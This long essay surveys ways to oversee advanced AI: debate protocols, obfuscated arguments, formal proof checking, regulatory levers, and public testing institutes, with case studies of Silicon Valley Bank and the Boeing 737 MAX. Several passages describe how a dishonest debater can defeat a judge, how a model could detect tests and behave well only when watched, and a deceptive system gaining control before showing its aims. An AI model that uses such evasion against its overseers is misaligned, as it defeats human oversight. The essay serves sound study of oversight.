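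Human judgement has no such algebraic form. A lawyer can tell you whether clause 7 is misleading, but the question has no meaning for a fractional value such as 7.3. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute thinks a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it still holds for such computations. One way to make it hold is to add a second prover who argues with the first.

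### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so they have no reason to collude.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, and would have been wrong to stop after Alice's objection. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about Alaska and Bali, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's argument.

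Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. Neither is assigned a position to defend, so they can give the same answer if they both think it is right.

The judge may need to do very little. Suppose a bank account has 1,024 transactions. Alice claims that the closing balance is £5,000, Bob says it isn't, and the judge has time to read only one receipt.

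1. Alice states the balance after transaction 512.
2. If Bob accepts that figure, her mistake must be in the second half. If he rejects it, there must be a mistake in the first half. They set the other half aside.
3. Alice states the balance in the middle of the half that remains, and Bob again accepts or rejects it.
4. After ten halvings, one transaction is left. They agree about the balance before it and disagree about the balance after it.
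5. The judge reads the receipt for that transaction and declares a winner.

If Alice's closing balance is wrong and the opening balance is right, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can always narrow the dispute to such a step. A million transactions would need only 20 halvings, and a billion only 30. Irving and colleagues use the same idea for counting prime numbers and for running a long simulation. More generally, they prove that with perfect play, debate lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE. This result holds even if the judge consults a black box, so it could apply to human judgement.

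### What has to go right

Debate needs a judge who can settle the final step. That is easy when the step is checking a receipt, but Irving and colleagues also consider a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages and uses concepts the judge doesn't know. They think a judge could still check a single inference, just as anyone can see that if all borogoves are mimsy and this is a borogove, then it is mimsy. They are less sure that people would do this reliably, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about the classical theory, which models the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly.

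Debate also assumes that the honest side can find the flaw. Bob can't expose a lie that is too clever for him, so he has to be about as capable as Alice. Using two copies of the same model roughly meets this requirement. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful.

Finally, training has to produce good play. The theorem assumes perfect debaters, which no real system is. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose practice at spotting lies, and then can be beaten by the first one to lie again. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that existing safety arguments based on debate need further assumptions about training and deployment before success implies honesty, and that an honest debater might still disclose information it shouldn't.

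### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers found countermeasures for many of them. For example, a debater would say something ambiguous and later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. The researchers countered this by letting the opponent question a separate copy of the debater, who didn't know what had been said since. They could not stop one trick, which they called the obfuscated argument.

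Factoring gives a simple example. A computer can quickly establish that a huge number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smallest factor into 1,024 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one range, but to say which, he would have to factor the number. In the bank example, he could add up the first 512 transactions himself, so he always knew which half to challenge. Here he can only guess at each halving, so his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024. If he misses it, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins.

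Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a careful judge, because it looks too different from a normal proof. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones. In their method for constructing such arguments, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. The debater defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

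The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says an argument contains a mistake he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say that about every long argument, including the sound ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert's confidence often comes from long experience, and she may be right without being able to give a layperson a chain of steps to check. The problem also affects amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into easier ones for an AI to answer.

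### Writing everything out

One reply is to make Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a human could check, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Bob goes through all the steps and points to one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that one. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing power, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

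They also handle chance and differences of opinion, which cause trouble for the halving procedure. If a calculation includes random events, a dishonest Alice could choose their outcomes so that each step is believable but the overall result is absurd, such as a coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. To prevent this, Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part (0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3), so neither can control the result. For matters of judgement, Alice predicts how people would answer, for example that three-quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. If Bob disagrees, the judge asks some raters. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, a measure of how strongly the conclusion depends on small changes in the probabilities of the raters' answers.

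The bigger limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument an AI can follow in a few steps may be far too long for the AI to write out in a form humans can check. Similarly, a programmer would have to document every line so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any question a reviewer could raise.

### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

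In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to splitting up the argument but give Bob an easier job. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the mistake.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability.
2. Alice splits her argument into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
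4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks he is wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice wins points from Bob by correctly predicting the direction of his errors. In one example, she makes ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but not which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. The subclaim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point, so her obfuscated argument wins her almost nothing.

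An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most do. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that fails if any one of them fails has a ρ of 10.

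With d levels of splitting, they prove that an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does, provided that she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob of limited size can hold her average payoff to at most

P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P is the share of questions that she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. So an Alice who is right 80% of the time gets at most about 80% of what an honest one could count on. She does best by answering correctly.

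This is a real advance on the original debate theorem, which gave the debaters unlimited computing power. However, the guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge can be wrong about a particular one. Bob's size also grows very fast with the number of subclaims in each round, and ten subclaims make him about a billion times larger. The proof only shows that a good enough Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him some other way.

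The protocol also can't distinguish a true but delicate argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, and it is, if the overseer can do without the rejected answers. Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling the two apart remains unsolved.

Three other researchers found and fixed an error in how the first version of the paper defined stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that they then designed with Brown-Cohen. Bob can either choose a subclaim to pursue or object that Alice's argument depends too much on small errors. If Alice says that two-thirds of published papers support her, Bob randomly picks one of the papers she counts as support. If most papers are actually against her, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she has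 misrepresented. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would reverse the result, so Bob objects and she loses.

If the debate goes down five levels, with 99 pieces of evidence at each, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Bob's chance of reaching a false claim in one debate is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 5,000 debates would catch a lie more than 99% of the time. This guarantee applies to each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems while treating human judgement as a black box, so further progress would have to use something about how people actually judge.

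Other researchers are trying to do without the second debater. Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can check a single prover by spot-checking some of the human judgements behind a result, as long as the result would still hold if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on the overseer running the model and therefore being able to return it to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something different, which is impossible when questioning a person.

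### Proofs that a small program can check

These debate protocols are a bad fit for mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Proofs are also where people need the protocols least. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could prove any mathematical subclaims in Lean, which checks proofs automatically, and debate only the rest.

Mathematics in 2026 shows how well the first half of that plan can work. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents showed that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", producing infinite speeds. People could accept the proof because a computer had checked it, as with the Riemann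 hypothesis two months later.

A proof checker like Lean relies on a small core program that compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. Nobody has to trust the agents that found the proof, which could be careless or dishonest, because persuasion has no effect on the checker. A system might still find a bug in the checker, which is a good reason to use several, as people did for the Riemann proof.

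A proof checker is a weak overseer, a program with no mathematical insight, but it can also catch mistakes that human experts have missed. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff translated it in 24 days, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

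### Why "this model is safe" is harder

Lean can check a claim only if someone has stated it exactly, and small differences in the statement matter. OpenAI's result was about fluids with an outside force acting on them. Terence Tao reported in November that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released a proof that month of blowup without an outside force. This is a different theorem, and mathematicians can see the difference because they agree on what every word in both statements means.

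Nobody has an agreed formal statement of "this model is safe". Someone who wanted to prove it in Lean could write down the model, which is only a very long list of numbers and some instructions for using them. She would also have to write down the world it acts in and what counts as harm. The same email could be a friendly reminder or blackmail, depending on who receives it and what they did last summer. If she left something out of her definition, the checker would happily certify a dangerous model. (The halting problem wouldn't stop her, since she only needs a proof about one program.)

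A weak overseer could prove a narrow claim about a system, for example that a program never changes files outside its own folder. That would be useful, but a model that can't change a user's files might still give terrible advice.

Debate is supposed to help with claims that are hard to define formally, because the judge supplies the judgement that a definition would otherwise have to capture. But the theory still needs the claim to have the right structure. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that work on scalable oversight generally assumes correct answers can be certified, and argues that the theory should focus on learning instead. What people count as harm seems much more like something a model has to learn from examples than something it can prove.

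Safety claims also tend to be delicate in the way that the newer protocols penalise. "This model will never cause a catastrophe" is false if there is a single exception. If Alice defends it by arguing that the model behaves well in each of a thousand situations, one error overturns her conclusion, so ρ is 1,000 and Bob can object. She would do better to argue that any one of three safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. All three claims would have to be wrong for her conclusion to fail, which brings ρ down to 1. But the judge would still have to tell whether each safeguard was enough by itself, and that may be as hard as the original question.

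## The view that institutions can govern what they do not understand

Governments oversee many things without fully understanding how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and nobody is sure how it works. Regulators allow it because trials showed that it helps and doctors know how to keep the dose below the toxic level. Similarly, a transport minister probably couldn't explain a jet engine, and bank supervisors "do not manage or run the banks", as the Federal Reserve put it in its 2023 review of a bank failure.

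Some people think that governments can oversee advanced AI in the same way. Officials would regulate the companies that build and use it, by setting conditions for doing business and making carelessness expensive. They would not have to look inside a model or judge its arguments, which is where debate and proof checkers have problems.

### Overseeing someone who knows more

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem, which arises when a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and wants something slightly different. For example, a homeowner can't tell whether her roof needs replacing and won't watch the roofer work. She can still do fairly well by getting a second quote and holding back part of the payment until it has rained.

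A regulator can do something similar with fines. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company £10 million, and that the regulator catches one skipped test in 20. A company that cares only about money will do the test if

p × F > S,

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and S is the saving. Here the fine has to be more than £200 million. The regulator needs to know whether the company did the test, but not how the test works. This reasoning stops working when the right fine is more than the company owns. A company worth £1 billion has no more to lose from a £1 trillion disaster than from a £1 billion one.

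A second principal-agent problem exists between the company and its model. A fine gives the company a reason to control the model but no new way to do so, and it gives the model no reason to behave. If the company can't make a model safe, a large enough fine can still deter it from releasing the model. So this view requires companies to notice when they should stop, but not to understand their models fully.

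Political scientists have studied the same problem in government, where elected legislators depend on officials who know much more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a disagreement among scholars. Some assume expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Others point out how much oversight legislators do and assume it is enough.

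*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways legislators can oversee officials, which it calls police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, legislators look for problems themselves, for example by inspecting a sample of an agency's decisions. With a fire alarm, they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, then respond to the complaints. The paper argues that the US Congress only seemed to neglect oversight because it preferred fire alarms, which take less of its time and direct its attention to problems voters care about.

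Testing a model before release is a form of police-patrol oversight, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Fire alarms are harder to fool this way because they respond to what the model does in ordinary use. A customer whose savings have disappeared can complain without knowing anything about neural networks. But somebody has to notice the harm, and may do so too late. Alarms also work badly inside AI companies, where a model may have no customers and only employees could complain.

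### Levers that work from outside

A licence lets officials stop a company without having to explain what went wrong inside its product. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits about three weeks later. The officials knew what the car had done and believed that Cruise had withheld part of the story, so they could act without finding the fault in its software. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think that losing its licence was a major reason Cruise fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival. They see a strong link between safety and success among self-driving companies, though they base this on only four, which is not much evidence.

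*Liability* leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which has to pay if they turn out to be inadequate. It works best when people can trace the harm to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. If a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually show it. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so it is hard to make anyone pay for it.

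Governments can also control chips and data centres. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and read its electricity meter without knowing what a model trained there has learned. These controls appeal to some people who otherwise reject the institutional view. The essay *Keep the Future Human* describes superintelligence as uncontrollable and recommends hard limits on computing power, because hardware is much easier to control than software.

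Narayanan and Kapoor expect less from such restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they argue that the models anyone can get are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions might therefore delay access by only a few months, and a cheaper way to train models could eliminate even that delay. They add that nuclear treaties had an advantage AI treaties would lack, because a bomb needs enriched uranium and there is no good way around that. Whether chips are similar enough to uranium for controls to be useful depends partly on the goal. A delay of a few months does little to stop a criminal who wants last year's model, but it might matter a great deal to someone trying to make the next model safe.

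Officials can read *incident reports* without understanding the AI model involved, but the company decides whether there is anything to report. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, perhaps partly because the law is unclear about what counts as serious.

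Institutions can also *limit where a system may act*. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. The rule works the same way whether the cause is a war, a typing error or a trading program that nobody understands. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest similar circuit breakers for AI, along with giving each system only the access that its task requires and making its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or the company would lose business to a competitor that didn't require approval.

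They put most weight on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or to steal passwords, so they would rather improve spam filters and browsers than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, whether the idea came from an AI model or a book.

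Resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as an advantage and which may help explain why the companies like it. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, now describes alignment as "only one part of the puzzle" in *Resilience in the age of AI* and backs work on resilience. But somebody else then has to pay, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little so far, because resilience needs legislators, many agencies and local bodies to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

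### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in these levers comes from their broader view that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. In their view, AI is a tool, people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and its effects on society will take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later tried to correct the misunderstanding that "normal" means unimportant.

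Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use the products well. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings, the work and the training around it. They expect hospitals and law firms to be slow with AI for similar reasons. They also think a system would have to prove itself on unimportant tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, a company would not put a robot in charge of a factory if it had robbed a shop when sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible.

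That works less well against a deceptive robot than a stupid one, because a deceptive robot could pay for the paperclips until it gained control of the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They point out that overseers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect lies, and set up several layers of defence in case one fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough system will get power, and try to make sure that it uses it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting that power.

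They also doubt that AI will leave people behind in the way the word "superintelligence" suggests, since people can use AI too. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that control is much easier if such predictions are right. So their claim is that no system in the world they describe will be far more capable than people with AI assistance, rather than that institutions could govern such a system. They say they don't know what comes after that world.

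Some later developments are awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan. They expected AI to race past people, as it did in chess, in only a few real-world cognitive tasks, and by the end of 2026 research mathematics looked like one of them. In November, they and Rishi Bommasani offered an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They argue that AI has improved very quickly at tasks where success is easy to verify, such as writing formal proofs, and that there is a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

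Kapoor and colleagues classify views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People who want to keep professions and institutions as they are take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They would respond to the objection that AI can't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years by asking whether trials could be faster. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

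Narayanan and Kapoor now say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and I think the argument from slow adoption is weakest here. Hospitals may take decades to reorganize, but an AI company can use its own model on the day it finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that criminals don't have to wait for institutions to adapt either. The essay *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection, that gradual effects don't make a technology continuous with earlier ones. But it also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right because AI *isn't* normal.

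### Organisations that no individual could match

Katja Grace's comparison with corporations supports this view too. No engineer could build an airliner alone, but Boeing can, and governments oversee Boeing.

Officials manage this partly by forming organisations of their own. It may also help, as Grace accepts, that companies consist of people. Whatever a company knows, at least one employee usually knows some of it, and that employee can resign, talk to a journalist or answer questions under oath. Companies also work at roughly the same speed as the officials who watch them.

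A company made of AI agents would have neither of these weaknesses. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem finished in less than four days, and some agencies can do little in that time. If such a group were hiding something, there might be no employee to ask. The comparison with organisations is therefore good while people direct most of the work, but it weakens as agents do more of it among themselves.

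### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, as technology firms deposited money there. Insurance didn't cover most of the deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. For example, a $100 bond that pays 1.5% a year for ten years is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

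The bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had seen many of these problems. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. In November 2021 they found six faults in how it managed its access to cash. Staff then wondered whether they could reasonably lower the satisfactory rating they had given in July. They later spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

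In April 2022, after the bank had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, its managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their money there. This reduced the measured risk without changing the actual risk.

The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. But they knew enough to do more than they did. They mainly lacked the will to act and a clear idea of who had the authority to decide. Formally, supervisors in San Francisco could change a bank's rating themselves, but in practice they sought agreement from staff in Washington, whose approval they also needed for enforcement action against a bank that large.

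Officials still disagree about why supervisors did not act sooner before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The 2023 review, under Michael Barr, partly blamed a 2018 law and later policies that loosened the rules and made supervisors slower to act. His successor, Michelle Bowman, published the main findings of a second review in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that the second review cleared the 2018 changes and blamed a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history". She had already objected to the firm that wrote it because of the firm's connections to Randal Quarles, who ran supervision at the Federal Reserve until October 2021. The Federal Reserve has not released the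 full review.

In October Bowman added that the bank had received 54 formal warnings since 2019 and that none addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 review, which lists warnings about both cash and interest rates, unless warnings about how a bank manages its risks don't count as warnings about the risks themselves. According to both reviews, though, supervisors had the information and didn't use it in time.

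Every finance student learns that bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so the case gives little support to the view that overseers only need better information. It is also a problem for the view that they can manage without understanding. People who aren't sure what they are looking at tend to wait for more evidence, and an official who waited to be certain about a frontier model might never act.

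### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one from Jakarta in October 2018 and one from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to bring it up.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft's crashes in September 2020. The report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, an automated flight-control system, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds.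 Several of the employees with delegated authority knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

Before the first crash, the FAA mostly lacked knowledge. It had the legal power to ask for more, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it relied on people whose employer stood to lose money from the answers. After the crash it knew much more. Its own staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had the authority to ground the fleet but lacked the will, so it issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when regulators in China,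 Europe and many other places had already done so.

Both regulators had strong powers but used them too late. Critics of the institutional view can fairly ask why the same kind of agency would do better with a harder technology. Its supporters can reply that flying remains extremely safe, that most banks don't fail, and that nobody writes official reports about the disasters regulators prevented.

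### Products that outthink their inspectors

A more serious objection is that a superintelligence might predict what an inspector will check and behave well only there. With MCAS, people at Boeing kept information from the FAA, but the software itself did the same thing whoever was watching.

Regulators have dealt with a simple case of a product that behaves differently when tested. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from the way the steering wheel moved, and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015. So an institution can catch a product that detects tests if someone thinks to check it elsewhere. But it took about six years, and Volkswagen's software could not detect the researchers'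 equipment and adapt to it. Engineers had also written the cheat on purpose, so investigators could find it in the code and prosecutors could question the people responsible.

Regulators of banks and aircraft have also learned most of what they know from failures that society survived. US authorities guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits two days after it closed. Airlines grounded the 737 MAX while Boeing fixed it, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating safety certification to manufacturers. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were a takeover, nobody would be able to tighten the rules afterwards. Smaller failures might come first and teach regulators enough to prevent a takeover, especially if AI improves gradually.

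This matters more for some controls than for others. Liability, incident reports and licence suspensions mostly come after the first harm, so they suit a technology that causes many small harms before it can cause a large one. Limits on chips and on what a system can access apply beforehand. They could still help against a system that would get past every inspector, provided someone imposed them in time. Whoever did so would have to act on less evidence than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had.

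## The view that the public needs its own independent experts

Officials who want to restrict a model before it does harm need evidence of what it can do, and most of that evidence comes from the company that built it. Komaitis (2026) points out in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that a few companies control much of the computing power, money and expertise behind frontier AI. Governments therefore risk depending on these companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

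This would be a problem even if every company were honest. A company decides which tests to run, how long to look for faults and what to tell officials, and it can make all of those decisions in good faith and still miss something. House buyers usually pay for their own survey for the same reason. The seller may not know about the damp either, but he has less reason than the buyer to look for it.

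In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at breaking into computer systems that only a handful of organisations would get it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the White House hastily set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, and the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama writes in Persuasion that Senator Mark Warner thanked God that the company was Anthropic, because a less ethical chief executive might not have been so careful. Fukuyama concludes that the government depends on the good intentions of the people who run AI companies. If one of them kept quiet about such a model, officials might first learn of the danger from an attack.

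Regulators can sometimes reasonably rely on a company's evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve drugs using trials that the drugs' makers pay for, but it employs statisticians who can reanalyse the raw data and doctors who can object to a trial's design before it starts. Advocates of independent public expertise mostly want something similar for AI. The state would need to be able to tell a good test from a bad one, even if it didn't run every test itself. The Federal Aviation Administration lacked that ability for the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

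Public experts would narrow the gap in expertise between the state and the companies, but they would still be less capable than a superintelligence. If nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI can tell whether a model is deceiving them, officials with the same training and access probably can't either. Those officials can still find out that nobody can tell, and explain this to ministers without worrying about the financial effect on the company.

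### What the experts would do

A model may pass a test that its developer knows in advance and still do badly in situations the test doesn't cover. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes that outside testers eventually write their own tests and keep them secret from AI companies, including his own. Governments can also run tests that companies can't, such as those that need secret information about nuclear weapons, which no company should collect. IFP would leave tests of general ability mostly to industry, which already does them well, and have public staff concentrate on questions such as whether a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor.

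Public experts would also interpret the companies' claims about risk, which takes some statistics. Suppose a company reports that its model refused all 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. A model that helps 3% of the time would still refuse 100 requests in a row about one time in 20. If people then made a million such requests, it would help with about 30,000 of them. Much of the work is slower. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed.

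Finally, the results have to reach someone with power. The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes making the director of a national testing centre the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put a warning in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call an emergency meeting of senior security officials. This would let people who find problems report them more directly to those who can act. Faster reporting wouldn't have helped much at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had identified plenty of problems but were slow to use the authority they already had.

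### Enlarging the state's testing institute

The simplest design is a government laboratory that tests models and reports the results to officials. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, already do this, but they depend on AI companies for access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time.

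CAISI is also small. IFP puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year, part of it a loan from another government fund, and has estimated the cost of doing everything the Trump administration has asked of it. A limited version of CAISI, which could run basic tests and set basic standards, would need $26 million a year. A fully equipped one would need $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The largest part of that, $24.6 million, would pay for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and following what other countries are doing would take $13.7 million, sharing the findings and negotiating international standards $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The rest would pay for computing, contractors, managers and support staff.

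These estimates could be too low. IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the staff who write tests can later switch to running them. Hassabis expects testers to update theirs perhaps every three months at first. His assumption seems safer, because tests have often become too easy for new models within a year or two. It implies that the centre could never move its test writers to other work.

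The FAS memo proposes a bigger centre, called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. One major expense is a secure place to keep models, because evaluators need a model's weights for some tests, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The memo therefore recommends a core facility with no connection to outside networks, strong enough to resist a hostile state. The facility needn't be large. Researchers have estimated that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to check frontier models, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1. But it would take a long time to build, so a government would have to start before it needed one.

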